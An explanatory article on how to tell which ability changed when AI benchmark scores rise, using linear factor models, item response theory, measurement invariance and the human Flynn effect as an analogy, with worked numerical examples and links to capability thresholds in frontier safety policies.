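# Identifying which ability changed when AI capability scores move

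## What it means to identify the ability behind a score gain

AI developers and independent testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Testers often combine the results from many items, or many benchmarks, into one aggregate score. When a new model gets a higher aggregate score than its predecessor, readers usually conclude, often correctly, that the new model is more capable. But the score alone doesn't show what the model has become better at or, in some cases, whether it has improved at all.

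An ability is a property of a model that affects its success on many tasks but that nobody can observe directly. Knowledge of facts is an obvious candidate, and planning over many steps may be another. A skill is a narrow ability, such as finding a certain kind of flaw in software. Which ability rose has to be inferred from the scores, and two different accounts of a model may predict the same scores. Statisticians call an explanation identified when it is the only one that fits the data and the stated assumptions.

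### Thresholds and totals

The problem matters in practice because AI companies, and now some laws, tie safety measures to particular abilities. A dangerous capability threshold is a level of a harmful or high-stakes capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by then. They most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds.

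Capability thresholds are usually worded specifically. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model in development, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Google DeepMind's *Frontier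 Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds on an analysis of the main paths to severe harm. Each threshold is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

Reports on new models tend to lead with overall results rather than the ability that changed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, opens with the rank of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and its 5-point gain over GPT-6 Astra. It then lists strengths in science and knowledge, but these are rankings against other companies' models, not comparisons with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). A 5-point gain could therefore come from 5 points on every benchmark, 20 points in one category and none in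 the others, or about 33 points on FrontierCode 2.0 alone, a coding benchmark with a 15% weight. None of the four categories matches a dangerous capability threshold.

Total scores are still useful in safety work. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment against the thresholds. A large enough jump is a reason to reassess the model, whatever caused it. Anthropic makes a total part of its threshold for automated research. One way to meet that threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in what Anthropic calls "AI aggregate capabilities". But the company must also find it plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and a total alone cannot establish that.

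Correctly identifying the skill that improved does not show whether a model has become more dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous only when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm for a particular actor. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, for example, but the reader would still need centrifuges. The guide adds that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent, so a general gain is a poor indicator of whether a model has crossed any one danger threshold.

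### A score as a weighted sum

The simplest mathematical link between scores and abilities is the linear factor model, which psychologists have long used for human tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, one for each benchmark. The list f contains the model's latent factors, which are unobserved variables that a researcher infers from correlations between scores and interprets as abilities. L is a table of loadings, the weights that give how strongly each benchmark's score depends on each factor. The error e covers everything else that affects the scores, such as an oddly phrased instruction, a wrong answer key or luck.

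Now compare an old model with a new one, and mark the new model's values with a prime. The change in scores splits exactly into three parts:

x′ − x = L(f′ − f) + (L′ − L)f′ + (e′ − e)

People who read a score gain as progress have the first part in mind, the change in abilities. The second part is a change in the loadings, which means the benchmark now weights abilities differently. For example, a model with 60 points of knowledge and 40 of planning scores 56 on a test that weights them 0.8 and 0.2. If the test's makers change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the same model scores 58. Psychologists call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance. The third part is a change in error. In this simple statistical model, it also includes the effect of any revision that makes a test easier for everyone by the same amount, though fuller versions account for that with a separate constant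 for each test.

### Two abilities and one average

Suppose that two benchmarks depend on knowledge (K) and planning (P) as follows, and leave error aside for the moment:

Test 1 = 0.8K + 0.2P

Test 2 = 0.3K + 0.7P

A new model's average on the two tests is 5.5 points higher. Because the average equals 0.55K + 0.45P, any pair of changes in K and P that satisfies 0.55ΔK + 0.45ΔP = 5.5 could explain the gain. Here are four such pairs.

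| What changed | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge +10, planning unchanged | +8.0 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Planning +12.2, knowledge unchanged | +2.4 | +8.6 | +5.5 |
| Knowledge +5.5, planning +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Knowledge +19, planning −11 | +13.0 | −2.0 | +5.5 |

If a safety threshold depends on planning, the same headline figure is compatible with a model having moved much closer to the threshold, stayed where it was, or moved further away. This matters especially when a developer wants to rule out a capability, which OpenAI could not do with Astra. The developer needs evidence against every explanation in which the relevant skill rose far enough to reach the threshold, and an average score doesn't provide that evidence.

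The separate scores show more clearly which ability changed. Suppose Test 1 rose by 8 points and Test 2 by 3. The two equations have one solution here, in which knowledge changed by 1.4 × 8 − 0.4 × 3 = 10 and planning changed by 1.6 × 3 − 0.6 × 8 = 0.

That answer depends on the loadings. If Test 1 actually weights the two abilities 0.6 and 0.4, the same gains of 8 and 3 imply that knowledge rose by 14.7 points and planning fell by 2. If the labels are swapped, so that the column marked "knowledge" is really planning, the calculation still produces an answer but assigns all ten points to the wrong ability.

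Researchers have to estimate loadings from the scores of many models, and they need assumptions to do it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates four latent abilities. To make them interpretable, it ties them to four benchmarks assumed to target distinct skills, including MATH (mathematics problems), IFEval (following instructions) and HellaSwag (common-sense inference). As one would hope, the ability tied to MATH loaded strongly on GSM8K, another mathematics test, and on MMLU, which has science and mathematics sections, and less on tests of common sense. But the ability tied to IFEval was strongly associated with TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative, so "instruction following" may not be the best name for what the two share. The names came from the choice of benchmarks, and correlations alone would not have supplied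 them. Correlations alone would not have fixed the loadings either, because one can usually rotate the factors into a different set that fits equally well.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write M(F) ∧ A → I to mean that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. They ask the researcher to define the inference, state the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In the example, M is the pair of gains, I is "knowledge rose by ten points", and A contains the loadings and the assumptions that they are the same for both models and that there is no serious error.

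They also describe a more modest inference, from a test score to the expected score on new questions of the same kind. This inference is sound if the model has not depended on the test data and the test has many questions drawn independently from one distribution. None of these conditions involves abilities, so a gain can be real and recur on new questions even if nobody knows which ability produced it.

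### Why similar tests identify little

Knowing the loadings is not always enough either. Replace the two tests with a pair that resemble each other more:

Test 1 = 0.6K + 0.4P

Test 2 = 0.5K + 0.5P

If knowledge rises by 10 and planning doesn't change, the test scores rise by 6 and 5 points. With exact scores, the equations still have a unique and correct solution. But if luck adds one point to Test 1, the tester sees gains of 7 and 5, and the solution becomes knowledge +15 and planning −5. If bad luck lowers the Test 1 score by one point instead, the solution is knowledge +5 and planning +5, which looks like a broad improvement. A one-point error on Test 1 moves the two ability estimates by five points each, in opposite directions. With the original pair of tests, the same error would have moved the knowledge estimate by 1.4 points and the planning estimate by 0.6.

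Errors of this size are common. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 independent questions correctly will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs one benchmark of 1,000 questions once and another of only 40 questions five times.

The similarity of the two tests would appear as a correlation between their scores. If knowledge and planning varied independently and equally across models, scores on the original pair would correlate at about 0.61, and scores on the new pair at about 0.98. The information about which ability changed is in the small part of each score that the other test does not share, and error distorts that part most.

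Kearns makes the corresponding point about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, or there is little reason to believe that they measure the same thing. They should also correlate more with each other than with a geography quiz. If all benchmarks correlate equally highly, that is evidence for some general attribute that helps with benchmarks, but not for a separate mathematical ability. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the estimate of the general attribute more precise but do little to show whether a separate mathematical ability exists.

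### Single questions

The linear model treats a whole benchmark as one number. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, goes down to single items and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The one-parameter version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as ability pulls ahead. The two-parameter version multiplies the gap by a further number a, the item's discrimination:

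P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Under the one-parameter formula, a model of ability 1 succeeds on an item of difficulty 0 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. If the item has a discrimination of 2, the probability is 0.88. Kearns uses a three-parameter version with a floor for lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice item with five options, the floor is 0.2, which raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.78.

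*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the two-parameter formula to language models. It fits a and b for every item, then scores a new model by finding the θ that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Two models with the same percentage correct can receive different abilities under this formula, because correct answers on sharply discriminating items count for more. θ is better weighted than a plain percentage, but it is still a single total for each model, so a rise in θ, like a rise in the average, doesn't show whether knowledge or planning improved.

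IRT also shows an ambiguity that is hard to see in percentages. The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so raising the model's ability by 0.5 has the same effect as making the item easier by 0.5. In the one-parameter example, either change raises the model's chance of success from 0.73 to 0.82. Testers handle this by holding item difficulties fixed across models, which is reasonable unless something makes an item easier for only one model.

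*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) presents a sharper case of the same problem, in tests where one model writes a question and then criticises another model's answer. If the answer survives the criticism, the question may have been easy, in which case the first model deserves a lower rating as a question-writer. Or the answer may have been wrong and the first model missed the error, in which case it deserves a lower rating as a critic and the second model deserves no credit. The result is the same either way, so no number of such results can separate the two ratings without some outside signal. The researchers merged question-writing and criticism into a single rating, which avoids the ambiguity but doesn't measure either skill separately.

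### Rival explanations of a gain

A score may rise because of a broad improvement in the model, one improved skill, contamination, better elicitation, or a change in the test. Several of these can happen at once, and the equation for a change in scores shows why they are hard to separate. With two tests and two abilities, comparing two models gives two observed score changes but eight unknowns: two changes in ability, four in loadings, and two in error. A third test adds one observed change and three more unknowns. More tests therefore help only if we also assume that most of the loadings did not change and that the errors are small or unrelated.

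A broad improvement raises most abilities together. It is the natural first guess when a developer has trained a larger model, since, as Kearns notes, size strongly influences performance on most tasks. An improvement in one skill should raise scores only on the benchmarks that load on that skill. Distinguishing the two requires benchmarks whose loadings differ enough, which is why the two near-identical tests above were so unhelpful.

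Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model can then score well from memory, and the gain belongs in the error term. In the first pair of tests, suppose that leaked answers added 11 points to Test 1 and nothing to Test 2. The average again rises by 5.5 points. A tester who solves the equations without suspecting a leak will report that knowledge rose by 15.4 points and planning fell by 6.6, though the odd fall in planning might make the tester doubt the result. If leaks instead added 8 points to Test 1 and 3 to Test 2, the scores would exactly match those from a ten-point gain in knowledge. Only evidence from outside the two scores, such as results on fresh or private items, could then reveal the leaks.

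Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, software and amount of computation that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. CSIS lists prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise among the things that make results vary substantially. If testers gave the new model more time or better tools than the old one, part of the gain comes from those changes, and rerunning the old model under the same conditions would show how much. Threshold tests are less simple, because the danger depends on what people could do with the model and its tools together. For this reason, Google DeepMind tries to add suitable software and extra computation in its threshold tests. A gain from better tools may therefore be a reason for concern without being evidence that the new model has an ability the old one lacked.

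Changes to a test are easy to overlook because its name often stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the benchmarks in its index and updated a fourth benchmark, whose old grading contained errors. Scores rose slightly although the tested models were the same. Most moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's later 5-point gain over its predecessor.

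In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) made a larger revision to the index, removing three benchmarks, adding two, upgrading three others and setting new weights. Claude Opus 5 had led in August with 63, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 now led with 58, but the lower score doesn't show a decline because the index had changed. The lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes or plans to publish) grew from 3 points to 12. Private test sets or held-out answers now made up 60% of the index, so the open-weight models may have lost an advantage that came from familiarity with public questions. Or the new benchmarks may give more weight to abilities in which those models were already behind. Either would widen the gap, so the two totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

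## Which ability rose when human IQ scores rose

Average scores on IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century in nearly every country with usable records. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Psychologists were trying to explain it long before anyone tested language models, and researchers still disagree about which ability rose, or whether it was a single ability.

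The gains are easy to miss because an IQ score is relative. Test publishers give the test to a representative sample, set that sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, and repeat this with a new sample some years later. Researchers can detect the Flynn effect by giving the same people an old and a new edition of a test, or by giving one unchanged test to successive generations (cohorts). In the first case, lower scores on the new edition mean that the population setting the average has improved.

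### How much scores rose, and on which tests

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries. Full-scale scores, which average several subtests, rose by about 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013, a total of roughly two standard deviations. An average person of 1909 would therefore score about 70 by recent standards, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the population of 1909 was intellectually disabled, so the gain must reflect something other than intelligence in the everyday sense.

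The gains also differed by type of test. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge, rose by 4.1 points per decade. The best-known fluid test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, where the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Scores on crystallized tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary, rose by 2.1 points per decade. After 1987 crystallized scores hardly rose, while fluid scores still rose by about 2 points per decade.

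*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examines score changes on individual subtests. It uses the records of 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children between 1957 and 1999. These records allowed comparisons between birth cohorts and between test editions in the same sample. Full-scale scores rose by about 3 points per decade of birth. Coding, a subtest of quick symbol-copying, rose by 5.2, and Vocabulary showed no significant gain in either comparison.

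The two methods ranked broader groups of subtests differently. Comparing editions showed mostly larger gains on the non-verbal half of the test, while comparing birth cohorts showed slightly larger gains on the verbal half (3.1 points against 2.9), a difference well within the margin of error. On Digit Span, a memory subtest, 12- and 15-year-olds even scored higher when a new edition came in, possibly because the new version was easier.

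### What measurement invariance requires

Before attributing a gain to an ability, a researcher needs to know that the test worked the same way in both cohorts. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (Wicherts and Dolan, 2010) defines this condition as people of equal ability having the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in average ability.

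To check this, researchers use the linear factor model with a constant added for each subtest:

y = τ + λη + ε

Here y is a person's score on the subtest, η is the latent factor and λ is the loading. The intercept τ is the expected score when the factor is zero. The residual ε contains luck and any specific skill that the other subtests don't share. Researchers first check that the same subtests belong to the same factors in both cohorts. They then require more and more of the model's parameters to be equal across the cohorts, and see whether the model still fits the data.

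With **equal loadings**, a one-point difference in ability makes the same difference to the score in both cohorts. Researchers can then compare how much the ability varies within each cohort, but they can't yet compare the averages.

If the intercepts match as well, people of equal ability get the same score on average. This allows a researcher to attribute a rise in average subtest scores to a rise in the factor. Psychologists call the combination strong invariance.

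**Equal residual variances.** Scores of equally able people are also equally spread out in the two cohorts. Adding this last condition gives strict invariance, under which a change in the overall spread of scores must come from the factor too.

The same problem exists for single questions, where it is called differential item functioning. An item functions differently if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly, for example because a mathematics question contains a word that one group rarely hears. In item response theory, if the item's difficulty differs between groups, which corresponds to unequal intercepts, one group has an advantage at every level of ability. If its discrimination differs, which corresponds to unequal loadings, the size of the advantage depends on ability.

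### How a shifted intercept imitates a gain

Suppose four subtests load on one general ability. In one scenario, that ability rises by 5 points. In the other, it doesn't change, but the new cohort grew up with pattern puzzles, which adds 12 points to everyone's matrices score.

| Subtest | Loading | Gain if ability rises by 5 | Gain if only the matrices intercept rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
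| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Matrices | 0.6 | 3 | 12 |
| Coding | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

The average rises by 3 points in both cases, so a researcher who divides that rise by the average loading will conclude each time that ability rose by 5. Checking the loadings won't reveal the mistake, because adding 12 points to everyone's score doesn't change the correlations within the cohort. Comparing the gains with the loadings will reveal it, because a rise in the factor would produce gains proportional to the loadings.

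Ability and the matrices intercept can both rise, in which case the gains on the four subtests are 4, 3, 15 and 2. Letting the matrices intercept differ between cohorts gives the right answer, a 5-point rise in ability and a 12-point rise in the matrices intercept. But the same gains also fit a 25-point rise in ability combined with falls of 16, 12 and 8 points in the other three intercepts. The first account is more believable because it needs only one subtest to have changed, but the scores can't confirm that assumption.

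Researchers often don't test the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan cite a review of 110 invariance studies from 2005, only 27 of which did. In their own example, an earlier team had found that a Dutch children's intelligence test had equal loadings for immigrant and majority children, and concluded that it had little bias. When Wicherts and Dolan tested the intercepts too, they found quite severe bias.

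However, a gain can be real even when the intercepts are unequal, because the inequality may reflect a real difference in the specific skill that the subtest measures. Whether to call that difference bias depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher interested in general ability has to set aside the 12 points on matrices, but one interested in how well people solve matrices would count them.

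### Five tests across generations

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied this method to the Flynn effect. They compared results from an earlier and a later cohort on each of five intelligence tests from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. The Danish cohorts were ten years apart and the Estonian ones about sixty. For each test, the researchers fitted a series of factor models, with increasingly strict requirements that parameters be equal across the two cohorts.

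Invariance failed on all five tests, mainly in the intercepts. Scores on some subtests rose more, and on others less, than any change in the common factors could explain. The factors may well have risen too, but they can't account for the whole gain. A rise in one general ability would also produce unequal gains if the loadings were unequal, so the gap between fluid and crystallized tests is weaker evidence than Wicherts and colleagues' finding that the gains didn't fit the loadings.

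### Gains and the general factor

An older and simpler method concerns only the general factor, or g, on which nearly all subtests load. Researchers correlate the subtests' g loadings with their score gains, reasoning that if g rose, the subtests that depend on it most should have gained most. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier pooled such results for more than 17,000 people in *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013) and found a correlation of −0.38, meaning that subtests with higher g loadings tended to show smaller gains.

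That result is weaker than it looks, because the correlation can be negative even when g rises. If general ability rose by 5 points, and there were also specific gains of 3 points on arithmetic, 3 on matrices and 6 on coding, the total gains on the four subtests in the table would be 4, 6, 6 and 8. Their correlation with the loadings would be −1, even though g went up. A positive correlation can also mislead. Gains of 8, 7, 7 and 6 correlate perfectly with the loadings, but g alone can't have produced them because they aren't proportional to the loadings.

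Pietschnig and Voracek also report larger gains on tests with low g loadings. But they didn't estimate a loading for each test. They classed crystallized tests as high, full-scale scores as medium and fluid tests as low, so this result largely repeats their finding that fluid scores rose more than crystallized scores.

Giangrande and colleagues modelled the change in g directly and then tested whether each subtest had gained more or less than its loading on g implied. Eight of the eleven did. Coding gained about 3 points per decade more than expected, and Vocabulary about 3 points less. These estimates are rough because the model fitted poorly by most of the usual standards, and each subtest's deviation was measured by assuming that the other ten had none.

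Giangrande and colleagues disagree with critics who call gains "hollow" when they don't follow the g loadings. They argue that the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't follow the g loadings exactly either, and nobody dismisses that harm. Their argument seems right, and it applies equally to AI. A model that improves only at finding software flaws may have gained no general ability and still be more dangerous.

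Recent Austrian data are even harder to explain with a single ability. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, scores in the general population rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between subtests weakened, perhaps because people's abilities have become more specialised. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that among about 200 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, verbal fluency scores rose by 0.32 points per year from 1992 to 2016, while verbal analogies scores fell by 0.30 points per year. If both subtests load positively on one ability, no change in that ability can raise one score and lower the other. However, the sample is small and highly selected, so it is weak evidence about the wider population.

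### Schooling, guessing, abstract thinking and health

Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that better schooling contributed to the rise in IQ scores but can't explain the large fluid gains. Better schooling is consistent with the rise in crystallized scores, which they found rose faster where income per person grew faster. But schools mainly teach knowledge, and the larger gains were on tests that need little of it. Researchers have also found gains in children too young for school, and gains that remain after controlling for education.

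People may also have become better at taking tests. Many fluid tests are multiple-choice, so a greater willingness to guess would raise scores without any improvement in reasoning. Two research teams tested this in 2013 and found that guessing explained part of the gains on both fluid and crystallized tests, but substantial gains remained after they corrected for it. Scores were also rising before group tests that reward guessing came into wide use.

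Flynn emphasised abstract thinking. A person in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have answered that you use one to hunt the other, while a modern child says that both are mammals and gets the mark. The Louisville data give this idea mixed support. Scores on Similarities, the subtest with questions of this kind, fell the most when a new edition came in, but between birth cohorts they rose slightly less than the subtest's g loading implied.

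Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, tested a more specific hypothesis, that later generations are better at seeing abstract relations between things that don't look alike. If so, particular items should have become easier than a general improvement would make them. They compared cohorts at the same ages on two series-completion tests, one with letters and one with words, and found the failures of invariance they had predicted. Better nutrition or longer schooling would not by itself predict which items changed, so this evidence helps separate the explanations more than another estimate of the total gain would.

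Better health could explain gains in very young children. It also fits the timing, since scores rose by about 7 points per decade between the world wars and by only about 2 during the Second World War. Pietschnig and Voracek suggest that hunger and stress may have caused the slowdown, but they didn't test this, and the war also disrupted schools. They favour a combination of causes, including education, nutrition and less disease, which is plausible, but a theory with so many causes can fit almost any pattern of gains.

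### Differences among people and change over time

A factor analysis of one cohort describes how people differ at about the same time, but not necessarily what changes from one generation to the next. In the example with the shifted intercept, both cohorts have the same correlations and therefore the same general factor, yet the whole gain came from familiarity with one kind of puzzle. An influence that reaches everyone equally creates no differences within a cohort, so a factor analysis of that cohort can't detect it.

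The same could happen with AI models. If every developer began training on a new kind of coding exercise, coding scores could jump across the next generation of models, and a factor estimated from last year's models would not explain the jump.

Sometimes a change in scores does reflect a change in the ability being tested. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found that German students' scores in figural reasoning, which matrix tests measure, fell over the decade. Because measurement invariance held, they had good grounds to attribute the fall to figural reasoning itself.

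## Whether leaderboards measure one ability or several

A leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, just as people who do well on one IQ subtest tend to do well on the rest. That pattern led psychologists to propose a general factor of human intelligence, and since 2023 researchers have applied the same statistical methods to AI models. Most have found one dominant factor, but their counts range from one factor to eight, partly because they used different methods, models and benchmarks.

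### Components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of these methods. A researcher puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

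If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first eigenvalue is

1 + (K − 1)r

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks and a first component that explained 79% of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.79, the first component would have an eigenvalue of 9.69, or 81% of the total variance. A large first component therefore mostly restates a high average correlation, and it doesn't show why the benchmarks correlate.

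PCA also has no error term, so its components mix what the benchmarks share with what is specific to each. Factor analysis separates the two with the linear model x = Lf + e, in which the factors f account only for shared variance and the error term e holds the rest. In exploratory factor analysis (EFA), the researcher chooses the number of factors and estimates a loading for every benchmark on every factor. A benchmark with loadings of 0.8 and 0.1 on two uncorrelated factors shares 0.8² + 0.1², or 65%, of its variance with them. The other 35% is in the error term, and EFA can't tell how much of it is luck and how much is a skill that only one benchmark tests, such as finding software flaws.

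### Rotation

A deeper problem with exploratory factor analysis is that different sets of abilities can produce exactly the same correlations. The table below gives two accounts of four invented tests. In the first, the tests depend on knowledge and planning, and in the second, on a general ability and a tendency to be better at planning than at recalling facts.

| Test | Knowledge | Planning | General ability | Planning over recall |
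|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Law exam | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Software project | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. For trivia and scheduling, the first account gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.15. The second gives 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.15. The two accounts also give the same correlations for the other five pairs, so testing more models would not help to choose between them. The second set of factors is the first set turned by about 37 degrees, which is why statisticians call this rotation.

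The size of the largest factor also depends on the rotation. Knowledge explains 55% of the shared variance in the first account, while general ability explains 73% in the second.

Suppose a new model gains 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 on the four tests. Both accounts fit these gains exactly. In the first, planning rose by 1 and knowledge didn't change. In the second, general ability rose by 0.6 and the tilt towards planning rose by 0.8.

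Researchers usually pick a rotation that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, because the resulting factors are easier to name. Some methods keep the factors uncorrelated, and others let them correlate. Both choices are conventions, and a factor that is easy to name is not necessarily a separate ability.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first factor analyses of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Across 29 models and 27 tasks, they found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, based on which tasks loaded on each. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, a trade-off that an average score would hide.

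The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few models, though a second, Bayesian analysis gave similar factors. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it. No other model scored above 1.04. The factor could therefore reflect any difference between those two and the other 27 models, not necessarily reasoning.

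In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They chose the tests to represent four abilities from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They found a strong general factor but only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

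### How many factors to keep

A factor analysis needs a rule for when to stop adding factors, since even random scores correlate somewhat by chance. In parallel analysis, the researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real data table, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied this rule to 156 models and ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. They kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

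Zhu's result is good evidence of a strong general factor but weaker evidence that there is nothing else. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second was 0.91, but it had to exceed 1.57, nearly two thirds of that remainder, to pass parallel analysis. When benchmarks correlate this strongly and the sample is this small, parallel analysis can fail to detect a real second ability.

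Other rules keep more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, which they interpret as skills. They combined Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a target of explaining 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this size, because it would typically keep more than a dozen factors even if the scores were random numbers.

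The evidence for some of the eight skills is also weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so this factor accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the task that reflects it best. Maimon and colleagues tested the factors' stability by removing 30% of the models, and the new factors were within 14 degrees of the originals. But they rotated the new set to match the original as closely as possible before comparing the two, so the result supports the eight-dimensional space more than the particular skills they named within it.

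### Model size and release date

A factor may dominate because of something that isn't an ability. Kearns suspected that model size (the number of parameters) could have this effect. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models, on 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A standard factor analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and tracked model size fairly closely (R² = 0.47).

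Kearns then fitted a model in which size affects the factors directly and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He concluded that the general factor was mainly a stand-in for size. But when he used the S-shaped curve without size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have split the dominant factor, so this result is little evidence that the factor stood in for size.

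A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of model size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of what the subtasks have in common, but far from all of it. Size could also cause a real general ability, in which case both explanations would be true.

Release dates can inflate a general factor in much the same way. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, but both improve every year. If the standard deviation of the yearly averages is twice that of models within a year, the two abilities will correlate at 0.8 when models from all years are pooled.

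Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined this effect in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five his core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after he removed the time trend from each benchmark. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error on that drop included zero. In both studies, much of the general factor remained after the adjustment.

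Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Among later models, it accounted for 64% on four of the benchmarks. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers added step-by-step reasoning, tools and coding-specific training. That may be right, but the groups were small, with seven models in each of the first two and four in the last. Saturation could also have contributed, because benchmarks correlate less when most scores are close to the maximum.

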